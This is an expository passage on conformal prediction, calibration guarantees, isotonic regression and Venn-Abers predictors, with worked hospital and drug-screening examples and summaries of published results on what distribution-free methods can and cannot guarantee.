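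Any nonconformity score gives valid coverage, but the choice of score determines which cases get large sets. If the classifier's probabilities are right, the score 1 − p gives the smallest sets on average for a given coverage, partly because it covers hard cases less often than easy ones.

Suppose half of all cases are easy, with one certain label, and half are hard, with three possible labels whose probabilities are 0.50, 0.32 and 0.18. The classifier outputs exactly these probabilities. With a 90% target and a large calibration set, conformal prediction keeps labels with a probability of 0.32 or more. The sets then contain the true label in every easy case but in only 82% of hard ones, so overall coverage is 91% and the average set has 1.5 labels.

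Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, attribute this unevenness to the use of one probability threshold for easy and hard cases alike. Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds labels from the most probable downwards until their total probability reaches a threshold. The nonconformity score is

s(x, y) = total probability of all labels more probable than y + u · p(y | x),

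where u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn once for each case. If the probabilities are right, the true label's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whether the case is easy or hard. A threshold near 0.9 therefore gives both kinds of case 90% coverage. The hard cases in the example now always get their first two labels, and the third 44% of the time. The average set grows from 1.5 to 1.67 labels.

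The easy cases keep their one label 90% of the time and get an empty set the other 10%, even though the classifier is certain and correct. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) argue from this that equal coverage for every case is a poor goal when a classifier can be very accurate.

A real classifier's probabilities contain errors, so the threshold has to come from the calibration set here too. If sets holding 93% of the estimated probability include the true label in 90% of the calibration cases, the threshold for 90% coverage is about 0.93.

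With many classes, adaptive sets can become very large. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested nine classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 20,000 images for calibration and 20,000 for evaluation. For the most accurate classifier, ResNeXt-101, adaptive sets with 90% coverage held 19.7 labels on average. Giving every image a set of two or three labels would have achieved the same coverage with an average of 2.42 labels. Adaptive sets grow so large because hundreds of labels have tiny probabilities, and the order of those labels is mostly noise. When the true labels of some calibration images rank far down among them, the threshold has to rise enough to include those true labels, which also adds many other unlikely labels to the sets.

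Their regularised version, RAPS, adds a penalty to the nonconformity score of labels far down the list:

penalty = λ · max(0, rank of the label − r).

If r = 5 and λ = 0.01, the first five labels have no penalty and the 25th has a penalty of 0.2. The calibration cases get the same penalties, so the coverage proof still applies. For ResNeXt-101, the penalties cut the average set size from 19.7 labels to 2.00.

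A strong penalty can reduce coverage for hard images, as a breakdown by set size shows. With another classifier, ResNet-152, and no penalty, sets of at most one label had 88% coverage and sets of more than 100 had 97%. A light penalty of λ = 0.001 made the sets smaller and narrowed the range of coverage to between 88% and 93%. With λ = 1, no set had more than about five labels, and coverage among the largest sets, which correspond to the hard images, fell to 83%.

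Regularisation shrinks adaptive sets less for newer classifiers. *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* (2025) reports results for an 80% coverage target. Adaptive sets averaged 10.9 labels for the older ResNet50 and 2.0 for ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer, while regularised sets averaged 2.95 and 1.21. Sets based on 1 − p were the smallest for both, at 0.98 and 0.85 labels. An average of 0.85 means that at least 15% of ViT-H-14's sets were empty. Its top label was right 89% of the time, so it could meet the 80% target even with some empty sets.

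### A threshold for each class

Uneven coverage is most harmful when the outcome that matters has the lower coverage. If the hospital lowers its target to 80%, the threshold becomes 0.60, so the sets keep labels with a probability of at least 0.40. Patients with a 20% predicted probability of a complication now get "no complication" alone, and patients with a 60% probability get both labels. The sets contain the true label for 82.5% of the 200 patients, but they cover all 120 patients without a complication and only 45 of the 80 with one, or 56%.

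Label-conditional conformal prediction prevents this by setting a separate threshold for each class. For a class y with n_y calibration cases, the threshold is the value of rank

⌈(n_y + 1)(1 − α)⌉

among the nonconformity scores of those cases alone. The method keeps label y for a new case if its nonconformity score is at or below the threshold for y. It doesn't need to know the new case's class, because it compares each candidate label only with calibration cases of that class. When the candidate is the true label, the new case is exchangeable with those cases, and the same rank argument gives a coverage of at least 1 − α within every class.

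At an 80% target, the hospital's thresholds are 0.80 for "complication" and 0.60 for "no complication", and every patient again gets both labels. The class-by-class guarantee holds, but this model is too weak to meet it with smaller sets.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured the problem in drug discovery, where the molecules of interest, such as toxic ones, are often the rare class. They trained random forests on four two-class datasets, used 1 − p as the score with a 90% coverage target, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

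| Dataset | Share of cases in the rarer class | Coverage of that class, one threshold | Coverage of that class, threshold per class | Average set size, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (blocks an enzyme) | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23, 1.23 |
| BBBP (enters the brain) | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05, 1.26 |
| Tox21 (stress response) | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12, 1.49 |
| ClinTox (toxic in trials) | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99, 1.75 |

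Overall coverage is an average weighted by class size, so a small surplus in the common class can hide a large shortfall in the rare one. On BBBP, the common class had 98.1% coverage, about 8 points above target. It has 3.3 times as many molecules as the rare class, so this surplus offset a shortfall of about 25 points in the rare class. ClinTox is close to the worst case, because sets that covered every harmless molecule and no toxic one would have 92% coverage overall, which is above the target.

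The gap can arise even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, because they tend to be low for a rare class and a single threshold can then exclude that class from most sets. The random forest's expected calibration error on BBBP was only about 0.04, so poor calibration doesn't explain the gap. A neural network that takes the molecule's structure as input in the form of a graph did no better on BBBP, covering 63.3% of the rare class.

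With class thresholds, the average set size on ClinTox is 1.75, as the last column shows. Since there are only two classes, at least three quarters of the sets contain both labels. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov treat a single label as a usable prediction and both labels as an abstention that sends the molecule to the laboratory, so at most a quarter of the molecules get a usable prediction. The 94.6% figure is also rough, because each test set held only about 28 toxic molecules. Still, sending most molecules for testing is much safer than almost never including the toxic label for a toxic molecule.

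Setting a separate threshold for each class requires calibration cases from that class. At a 90% target, a class with fewer than nine cases has no finite threshold, so its label appears in every set. This becomes a serious problem with thousands of classes, many of them rare. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) studied two collections of plant and animal photographs with 1,081 and 8,142 classes. Existing methods produced either small sets that often left out rare species or extremely large sets that covered them. One of their compromises takes a weighted average of each class's own threshold and a single threshold shared by all classes, and the analyst chooses the weight. This method guarantees only overall coverage, not coverage for each class.

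Mondrian conformal prediction generalizes the label-conditional method by setting a separate threshold for each group that the analyst defines in advance from features, labels or both. A hospital could use it to require 90% coverage separately for women with a complication and men with a complication, as long as each group has enough calibration cases.

### Errors other than a missing label

So far an error has meant that the set leaves out the true label. Some problems have errors of degree. A patient may have several diagnoses at once, for example, and a set that misses one of four is better than a set that misses all four. Conformal risk control replaces the yes-or-no error with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of a patient's diagnoses missing from the set, and keeps the expected loss at or below α. It chooses the strictest threshold for which

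(sum of the losses on the calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With the ordinary yes-or-no loss, 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, this allows one error, so the threshold is again the 18th smallest value, 0.72.

The guarantee requires a loss that never rises as the sets grow. A loss that also penalised false diagnoses could break this requirement, because a larger set may contain more of them. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that for some losses that break it, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to such losses when the procedure for choosing the threshold is stable, meaning roughly that adding one more case would barely change the result.

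## What does each method guarantee, and what can no method guarantee?

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for any population distribution as long as the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Whether a doctor can get an equally strong guarantee for a probability depends on which probability the doctor wants and on how many different values the predictor can output.

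### Three targets

Gupta and colleagues compare three targets for a two-class classifier. Each requires a statement to hold with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the calibration set and the new case. They assume that the calibration cases and the new case are drawn independently from one population.

- **Calibration:** the corrected probability h(X) is within ε of the event rate among cases that share it, so |E[Y | h(X)] − h(X)| ≤ ε.
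- **Confidence interval:** a range C(X) contains the true probability given the features, E[Y | X].
- **Prediction set:** a set S(X) contains the label Y.

Calibration amounts to a confidence interval for a less specific probability, the event rate among cases with the same prediction. If a prediction is within 0.05 of that rate 90% of the time, the prediction plus or minus 0.05 is a 90% confidence interval for the rate. Conversely, if such an interval is never wider than 0.1, its midpoint is a prediction calibrated to within 0.05.

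Intervals for the probability and prediction sets for the label look much less alike. Suppose every patient has a 50% risk of a complication. Someone who knew this could give an interval of zero width at 50%. Prediction sets with 90% coverage would have to include both labels for at least 80% of patients, because a single label is right only half the time. It seems natural to expect a method with enough data to come close to the zero-width interval.

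### No narrow interval for each patient's risk

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves that no method can guarantee narrow intervals for patients' true probabilities if the intervals must be valid for every distribution. The result applies when no two patients have exactly the same features, as happens when the features include a precise measurement. A valid 90% interval for a patient's true probability must then also contain the patient's label, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time.

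The proof replaces the population with a pool of a billion patients drawn from it. The calibration cases and the new case are then drawn from this pool with replacement. Each combination of features in the pool belongs to one patient with one outcome, so the true probability given the features is 0 or 1 and equals the label. The guarantee also applies to the pool, so the interval contains the label 90% of the time. A few thousand draws from a billion patients almost never include the same patient twice, so they have practically the same distribution as draws from the population itself. The intervals must therefore also contain the label 90% of the time for the population.

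If every patient's risk is 50%, a method can do this only if its intervals run from 0 to 1 for at least 80% of patients. Barber's full bound is stricter and requires an average length of at least 0.9. The minimum average length is 0.75 for a constant risk of 20% and 0.25 for a constant risk of 5%. More data doesn't reduce any of these figures. Barber also constructs a procedure whose intervals approach the minimum length whenever the risk can be estimated accurately from the data, so there is little room to improve the bound.

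If the analyst assumes that risk changes smoothly with the features, and specifies how smoothly, classical statistical methods give an interval that narrows as data accumulate. Its coverage is guaranteed only if the assumption holds.

### Curves and bins

The event rate among cases with the same score is an easier target. If a classifier gives every case the same score, this is the overall event rate, and a short interval around the observed rate is enough. But if every case has a different score, the target is as specific as before, and the pool argument applies again.

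Gupta and colleagues show that distribution-free calibration, even with unlimited data, requires a predictor with at most countably many output values, meaning values that one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Some of those values must recur, so the analyst can compare them with outcomes, whereas a predictor that can output any number between 0 and 1 may never produce the same value twice.

Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration all fit strictly increasing curves, so cases with different scores always get different corrected probabilities. The cases that share a corrected probability are exactly those that shared a score, and

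E[Y | h(X)] = E[Y | f(X)].

For a classifier with a continuous range of scores, none of these methods can guarantee calibration to within less than 0.2 at α = 0.1, however large the calibration set. A guarantee to within ε would make h(X) ± ε a distribution-free interval of width 2ε for the event rate at each score. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for any such classifier, some distribution forces these intervals to have an average width of at least 0.5 − α, so 2ε must be at least 0.4 when α = 0.1.

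Two methods can give almost the same probabilities even though only one of them is calibrated. In an artificial example, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the event occurs exactly when the twentieth decimal digit of the score is odd. The labels in any realistic sample look like coin tosses, so Platt scaling and histogram binning both give probabilities close to 0.5. Platt scaling gives each score a slightly different probability, so the cases that share a probability either all have the event or all lack it, and the calibration error is about 0.5. Histogram binning is calibrated because it gives every score in a bin the same probability, and each bin mixes odd and even digits, so about half of its cases have the event.

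The theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution, including absurd ones like this. It doesn't imply that Platt scaling gives poor probabilities, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that methods without the guarantee perform well in practice. When the event rate changes gradually with the score and the logistic curve has roughly the right shape, Platt scaling may well be more accurate than binning on the same data. The guarantee also doesn't make a prediction useful, since predicting the observed event rate for every patient satisfies it.

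For binning, the guarantee comes with an explicit margin. Suppose the analyst has fixed B bins, and a bin holds N calibration cases with an observed event rate r. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, every bin satisfies

|true rate − r| ≤ √(2r(1 − r) ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N.

With ten bins of 1,000 cases each and α = 0.1, the margin is 0.07 for a bin with an observed rate of 50% and 0.03 for one with an observed rate of 2%. Gupta and colleagues recommend ending any recalibration with some form of binning, which could be applied after fitting a curve.

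One proof of a calibration guarantee for histogram binning requires one part of the calibration data to set the bin boundaries and another to estimate the rates. In *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) found that this split substantially worsened performance on credit default data. They proved a guarantee for the usual version of the method, which uses the same cases to set the boundaries and estimate the rates. The guarantee holds because, once certain cases' scores have fixed the boundaries, the cases between two boundaries still behave like independent draws from that range of scores.

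Independence matters more when the cases are pixels. A program that outlines a tumour in a scan predicts a label for every pixel, and neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label, so a thousand pixels carry less information than a thousand separate patients. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* extends the binning guarantee to this setting by widening the margin according to how strongly pixels depend on one another. Each image contains so many pixels that 50 calibration images can be enough for a tight margin, but the analyst has to estimate the dependence.

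Continuous scores also make calibration hard to check. *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference* (Areces, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) shows how many cases a test needs to reliably distinguish a perfectly calibrated model from one with a given calibration error. For a model with d distinct scores, that number grows at least as fast as √d, so 100 times as many scores requires at least ten times as many cases. With a continuous range of scores, no number of cases is enough in the worst case, so no estimator of expected calibration error works for every distribution.

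### What isotonic regression guarantees

The argument against strictly increasing curves doesn't apply to isotonic regression, because it gives all the cases in a block the same probability. The guarantee for a fixed set of bins doesn't apply either, because the data determine the blocks, and their number can grow with the sample. Isotonic regression is perfectly calibrated on its own calibration set, but as *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) notes, this doesn't guarantee calibration on new cases, which come from the population and not from that sample.

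In *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) gave the first nontrivial distribution-free bound on the method's expected calibration error (ECE) for new cases. They started by counting how many different probabilities the method can output.

Each output is a fraction: the number of positive cases in a block divided by the number of cases. To get as many different fractions as possible from n cases, the blocks should be as small as possible. Blocks of one case can give only 0 and 1. A block of two adds 1/2, blocks of three add 1/3 and 2/3, and blocks of four add only 1/4 and 3/4, because 2/4 equals 1/2. Ten cases therefore allow at most five values, which use 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 cases. The ten-case example earlier had four. With 18 cases the maximum is seven, and these labels, in order of score, reach it:

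0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 0 | 1

Within each block, the positive cases come first, so the algorithm pools them with the negative cases that follow. The fitted values are 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1.

Number theory gives the general count. There are about 3K²/π² fractions between 0 and 1 with denominators up to K, and a block for each of them takes about 2K³/π² cases in total. Setting the second figure equal to n and solving for K gives a maximum of about

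3n^(2/3) / (4π²)^(1/3) ≈ 0.88 n^(2/3)

distinct values. An earlier result by Dimitriadis and colleagues had a 3 in place of 0.88. For 1,000 cases the new maximum is about 88, so an average block holds at least 11 cases, whatever the labels.

The second half of the proof turns this count into a bound on the error. ECE is the sum, over blocks, of the share of the population in the block times the gap between its fitted and true event rates. Since the data choose the blocks, the analyst can't treat them as fixed in advance. Rossellini and colleagues therefore bound the sampling error for every possible interval of scores at once. For an interval that holds a share p of the population, the error in its share of cases, or of positive cases, is at most roughly √(p ln n / n). The shares of k blocks add up to 1, so the sum of their square roots is at most √k, and

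ECE ≲ √(k ln n / n).

Substituting the largest possible k, which is of order n^(2/3), gives a bound of order n^(−1/6) √(ln n). The table shows how slowly this bound falls as n grows, ignoring constants. The last column gives the faster rate that van der Laan and colleagues proved in 2023, assuming that the true event rate's total movement up and down is bounded as the score rises.

| Calibration cases | Most distinct values | No assumption: n^(−1/6) √(ln n) | With the assumption: n^(−1/3) |
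|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 88 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | about 8,800 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

A thousand times more data reduces the distribution-free bound on ECE by a factor of only 2.2. With the proof's constants included, the bound at 90% confidence doesn't drop below 1 until the calibration set has more than a billion cases. ECE can never exceed 1, so the bound can't help anyone decide how many patients to recruit.

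The bound is probably very loose. Rossellini and colleagues expect a calibration error of order n^(−1/3) when the true event rate rises with the score, and their simulations suggest that the number of blocks in independent data grows only like n^(1/3). The theorem still shows that, with enough data, isotonic regression becomes calibrated for any distribution, even if the classifier ranks cases badly. Platt scaling has no such guarantee.

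The theorem covers the version of isotonic regression that assigns each new score to an existing block, but not linear interpolation between blocks, because interpolation gives a different probability to every new score that falls in a gap.

### Coverage on average and coverage for each patient

Conformal prediction can promise coverage for any classifier, including one with continuous scores, because it promises only an average. This is marginal coverage, and it can hide large differences between patients. Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients are under 70, and the sets contain the true label for 98% of them. For the older 20%, the sets contain it only 58% of the time. Overall coverage is

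0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%,

exactly as promised. The hospital's older patients get a wrong set 42% of the time, about four times the advertised rate.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a method with an advertised error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women. Both groups can object, because the men's sets are wrong too often and the women's are probably larger than they need to be.

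Conditional coverage would rule this out. It requires

P(the set contains Y | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for essentially every combination of features x, so the 90% would apply to each patient's own circumstances. Vovk proved that a distribution-free method can achieve this only with sets that are nearly useless. For any patient whose exact features have zero probability of recurring, such a method must include each possible label at least 1 − α of the time. At 90%, the average set then has at least 1.8 labels when there are two classes and nine when there are ten. That is no better than ignoring the data and giving every patient all the labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

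To see why, suppose a method leaves out the label "complication" more than 10% of the time for a patient with features x. Now suppose the population changes so that every patient with features very close to x has the complication. If the affected region is small enough, the calibration set will almost certainly contain nobody from it, so the method's output stays the same. The method still leaves out "complication" more than 10% of the time for this patient, but that label is now always true, so the guarantee fails. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same impossibility with a different argument.

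The argument does not hold if exact combinations of features recur. Three yes-or-no features give only eight kinds of patient, so a hospital with enough calibration cases of each kind could set a separate threshold for each. It could not do this with laboratory values or images, because exact combinations rarely recur.

A natural compromise is to protect every group above a certain size. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) considers a guarantee for every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Raising the overall coverage target to 1 − αδ is a crude solution that always works. For 90% coverage in every group that includes at least 10% of patients, the target becomes 99%. Errors then affect only 1% of patients, and even if they all fell in a single group of 10%, that group would still have 90% coverage.

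Such sets are much larger than 90% sets, and Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better. Their theorem concerns intervals for numerical outcomes, such as a fall in blood pressure. The difficulty arises because "every possible subgroup" includes arbitrary collections of dissimilar patients that no doctor would consider a group.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

The guarantee is possible once the analyst specifies the groups. If the groups don't overlap, Mondrian conformal prediction, described earlier, sets a separate threshold for each. In the two-group example, the threshold for older patients would rise to bring their coverage to at least 90%, making their sets larger, while the sets for younger patients could shrink. The same approach works for ranges of a continuous feature such as age, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains, but coverage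 can still vary within each range.

Groups often overlap, since a patient can be over 70, diabetic and female. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each group and give each patient the highest threshold among that patient's groups. The coverage guarantee then holds for every group, though some groups get larger prediction sets than they need, and finding the highest threshold may be hard when there are many groups.

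The number and variety of groups limit how accurate such a guarantee can be. Areces and colleagues measure the variety by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, which is the largest number of patients that the family of groups can divide in every possible way. If a hospital uses ten age bands and counts any combination of bands as a group, d is 10. They proved that, in the worst case, the coverage error for a family of groups can't shrink faster than

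√(dα(1 − α) / n),

up to a constant. For the age bands, this error is the average gap between a band's coverage and the target. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 cases, the formula gives about 0.03 for ten bands and 0.09 for 100, before the constant. Protecting ten times as many bands equally well takes about ten times as many cases, and with infinitely fine bands the guarantee disappears.

A method that Gibbs, Cherian and Candès proposed in 2023 achieves essentially this rate. It fits the conformal threshold as a function of the features instead of using a single number. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that some other methods adjust the conformal procedure so that coverage varies less between patients in experiments, but still guarantee only the marginal rate.

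Marginal coverage is also an average over calibration sets, but the same method provides a stronger guarantee about how coverage varies between them. Vovk showed that with 1,000 independent calibration cases and a 90% target, at least 95% of calibration sets give coverage of 86% or more.

### Misreading a 90% set

The 90% in a 90% prediction set describes the procedure over many patients, even though the method uses each patient's features to build the set. Readers easily take it to mean that a particular patient's diagnosis has a 90% chance of being in the set. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica puts this first in a list of misconceptions from medical papers. One example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that presents conformal prediction as a tool for "personalized measures of uncertainty".

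With two classes, a prediction set that includes both labels has a 100% chance of containing the true one, and an empty set has a 0% chance. A 90% coverage guarantee therefore doesn't mean that each patient's set has a 90% chance of containing the true label.

The figure for single-label sets can be well below 90%. Suppose half of the patients get both labels and half get one. The sets with both labels are always right, so overall coverage reaches 90% when the single labels are right only 80% of the time:

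0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%.

A doctor who sends the uncertain patients for more tests and acts on the single labels would then be wrong for one patient in five, even though the method meets its guarantee exactly. The hospital has to measure the accuracy of single labels separately, on labelled cases.

Jessica also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing conformal prediction as a whole because its simplest version guarantees only average coverage. Versions with a separate threshold for each class or group guarantee average coverage within each one.

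## Can isotonic regression and conformal prediction be combined?

Conformal prediction has a useful guarantee even with a small calibration set, but only for sets of labels. Isotonic regression gives probabilities, but its distribution-free guarantee is too loose to help with realistic amounts of data. The Venn-Abers predictor combines the two by trying each possible label for the new case, as full conformal prediction does, and using isotonic regression to get a probability for each try.

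Vovk and Petej (2014), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, introduced the method. "Abers" is made of the initials of Ayer, Brunk, Ewing, Reid and Silverman, who published the isotonic regression algorithm in 1955. The original version retrains the classifier for each candidate label. Vovk and colleagues developed a cheaper, inductive version, which trains the classifier once and uses a separate calibration set. For a new case with score s, it works as follows:

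1. Add the new case to the calibration set with label 0, fit isotonic regression, and call the fitted value at s p₀.
2. Replace the label with 1, fit again, and call the new value p₁.
3. Report the pair (p₀, p₁).

Both numbers are estimates of the probability that the label is 1, and p₀ is always the lower one. The pair depends only on where s falls among the calibration scores, so a program can compute every possible pair in advance and look up the right one for each new case.

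In the ten-case example from the isotonic regression section, a new score of 0.60 falls inside the block with scores of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, where two of the three cases are positive. If the new case is labeled 0, the block has two positive cases out of four, so p₀ = 0.50. If it is labeled 1, the block has three out of four, so p₁ = 0.75. Plain isotonic regression gives 2/3.

A new score of 0.97 is higher than all ten calibration scores, so it joins the top block, which contains two positive cases. Assigning the new case label 0 lowers the block's positive rate to 2/3, and assigning it label 1 leaves the rate at 1. The resulting pair is (2/3, 1), whereas plain isotonic regression predicts 1.

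### What the guarantee says

Let Y be the new case's true label, and let P_Y be the member of the pair that matches it: p₁ if the event happens and p₀ if it doesn't. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, P_Y is perfectly calibrated:

E[Y | P_Y] = P_Y.

To prove this, we add the new case, with its true label, to the n calibration cases and fit isotonic regression to all n + 1. The new case's fitted value is then P_Y. Suppose we know these n + 1 cases but not which one is new. By exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. Each fitted value equals the share of positives among the cases that have it, so a new case with a fitted value of p is positive with probability p. This is true for every possible collection of n + 1 cases, so it is also true on average.

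For example, suppose the new case at 0.60 is positive. The enlarged block then has four cases, three of them positive, so its fitted value is 3/4. Each of the four is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new one is positive is also 3/4.

The smallest example has one calibration case. Suppose every patient has a 20% risk and the classifier gives everyone the same score, so the calibration case and the test case always share a block. The last column shows the pair of probabilities combined into one number, using a formula explained below.

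| Calibration label | New label | Probability of this row | Pair | P_Y | Merged value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64% | (0, 1/2) | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 16% | (0, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 16% | (1/2, 1) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4% | (1/2, 1) | 1 | 2/3 |

P_Y is 1/2 in the two middle rows. These rows are equally likely, and the new label is 1 in exactly one of them, so the label is 1 with probability 1/2, as the theorem requires. The label is never 1 when P_Y is 0 and always 1 when P_Y is 1.

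The example also shows that the theorem's guarantee is weak. Nobody can tell which member of the pair is P_Y until the outcome is known, when the prediction is no longer useful. A method that always reported the pair (0, 1) would have the same guarantee, because its P_Y would equal the label. The guarantee is therefore informative only when the two numbers are close, so that it hardly matters which one is P_Y.

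Even a valid, narrow pair can be unhelpful. Vovk and Petej point out that a method can ignore the features, count the k positives among n cases, and report k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1). For the 200 hospital patients, 80 of whom had the complication, this gives every new patient the pair (0.398, 0.403), which doesn't help the hospital choose whom to watch. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee holds whatever the quality of the classifier, but a better classifier gives more useful output.

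### Merging the pair into one probability

Most decisions need a single probability. Vovk and colleagues choose the number p that limits the damage whichever label is true. If the label is 1, reporting p instead of p₁ adds ln(p₁/p) to the log loss. If it is 0, reporting p instead of p₀ adds ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)). Raising p reduces the first penalty and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This gives

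p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

For the pair (0.50, 0.75), p is 0.60, and the penalty is 0.22 for either label. The same reasoning with the Brier score gives p = p₁ + (p₀² − p₁²)/2, which is 0.594 for this pair. Vovk and colleagues found virtually no difference between the two formulas on real data.

| New score | Plain isotonic regression | p₀ | p₁ | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
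| 0.40 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| 0.97 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.75 |

In all four rows the new case joins an existing block without disturbing the others. If that block has N cases, a of them positive, then p₀ = a/(N + 1), p₁ = (a + 1)/(N + 1), and the merged value is

(a + 1)/(N + 2).

This is the rate the block would have with one extra positive and one extra negative case. It pulls every estimate towards 0.5, strongly in small blocks and hardly at all in large ones.

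Vovk and colleagues proved that the merged value lies between 1/(k₋ + 2) and 1 − 1/(k₊ + 2), where k₋ and k₊ are the numbers of negative and positive calibration cases, so it can never be 0 or 1. Platt's softened labels keep his method within the same limits, which are 1/7 and 6/7 for the ten cases. If the case at 0.97 is negative, the merged value gives a log loss of 1.39, compared with infinity for plain isotonic regression.

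The pull towards 0.5 can be a drawback when events are rare. If none of the 50 cases in the lowest block is positive, a new case there gets a merged probability of 1/52, or 1.9%. If the true risk is 0.1%, this estimate is nearly 20 times too high. It may still be better than 0, but a hospital that adds up such predictions over thousands of low-risk patients would expect far too many events.

Merging also loses the guarantee. In the example with one calibration case, the merged value is 1/3 or 2/3, depending on the calibration label. The new patient's risk is 20% either way, so neither value is calibrated. The proof works because the new case enters the fit with its true label, like the other cases. The merged value must be computed without that label, so the new case is no longer interchangeable with the rest.

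The Venn-Abers method belongs to a wider class called Venn predictors, which group the new case with similar calibration cases and report the group's event rate for each candidate label. Vovk and Petej proved that, under mild conditions, any method that has this kind of perfect calibration and doesn't depend on the order of the calibration cases must include both numbers from some Venn predictor in its output.

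### What the width of the pair means

When the new case simply joins a block of N cases, the pair is 1/(N + 1) wide, which is 0.25 for the block of three in the example and about 0.001 for a block of 1,000. A wide pair therefore means that few calibration cases affect the prediction, and a single label could change it substantially.

The gap between the two probabilities can be even wider when the new case's score falls between blocks. A score of 0.20 lies between a block with a rate of 0 and one with a rate of 1/3. With label 0, the new case gets a probability of 0. With label 1, it joins the next three cases, and because two of the four are positive, it gets 1/2. Plain isotonic regression with linear interpolation would report 1/6, and a reader couldn't tell from that number how fragile it is. For this reason, Vovk and Petej advise against discarding the pair, and say they merge it only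 to compare methods by their losses.

But the Venn-Abers pair isn't a confidence interval for the risk. Suppose the hospital's model gives a new patient a 20% prediction. Of the 100 calibration patients with that prediction, 35 had the complication, so the pair is (35/101, 36/101), or 34.7% to 35.6%. A 95% confidence interval for the event rate in this group runs from about 26% to 44%. The width of the pair reflects the effect of adding one case to a group of N patients, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. The pair can be this narrow and still satisfy the Venn-Abers guarantee because the guarantee, like marginal coverage, is an average over calibration sets. Someone who reads the pair as the likely range of this patient's risk will be much too confident.

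### Other outcomes and other losses

van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, extend the idea to any outcome and a broad class of losses. They call a prediction calibrated for a loss if no remapping of the predictions would reduce the expected loss. For squared error, this is the usual definition of calibration. Their procedure adds the new case with every possible outcome in turn, recalibrates each time, and collects the results in a set. By the same exchangeability argument, the set contains a perfectly calibrated prediction, namely the one from the fit with the true outcome.

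The recalibration step can use isotonic regression, histogram binning or a regression tree, because all three group cases and predict the best constant for each group. The choice affects the width of the set. If each bin holds one case, the set includes every possible outcome, while putting all cases in a single bin makes the set narrow but practically the same for everyone.

Switching to the quantile loss connects this method to conformal prediction. That loss is lowest, on average, when the prediction is a chosen quantile of the outcome, and a conformal threshold is a quantile of nonconformity scores. van der Laan and Alaa also define a version that requires calibration within subpopulations. The method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès for coverage within chosen groups is a special case of this version with the quantile loss. So Venn-Abers prediction and conformal prediction with group guarantees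 are versions of the same procedure with different losses.

For a numerical outcome with known limits, such as a hospital stay that can't exceed 30 days, it is enough to try 0 and 30 in place of the labels 0 and 1. Without an upper limit, the new outcome could be arbitrarily large, and the interval would be infinite. Petej and Vovk (2026), in *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*, solve this by clipping extreme outcomes to the range of the calibration outcomes. With 999 calibration patients, the probability that the new patient's stay falls outside that range is at most 2/1,000, by the same rank argument that gives conformal coverage. The interval then contains a perfectly calibrated prediction of the clipped stay. For outcomes such as insurance claims, where a few huge values can account for much of the average, the clipped average may be noticeably lower than the real one.

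Petej and Vovk also merged each interval into a single prediction and compared it with those of standard regression algorithms. The improvement was smaller than they had hoped, and it disappeared on smaller datasets. That is disappointing, because a finite-sample guarantee should be most valuable on small datasets.

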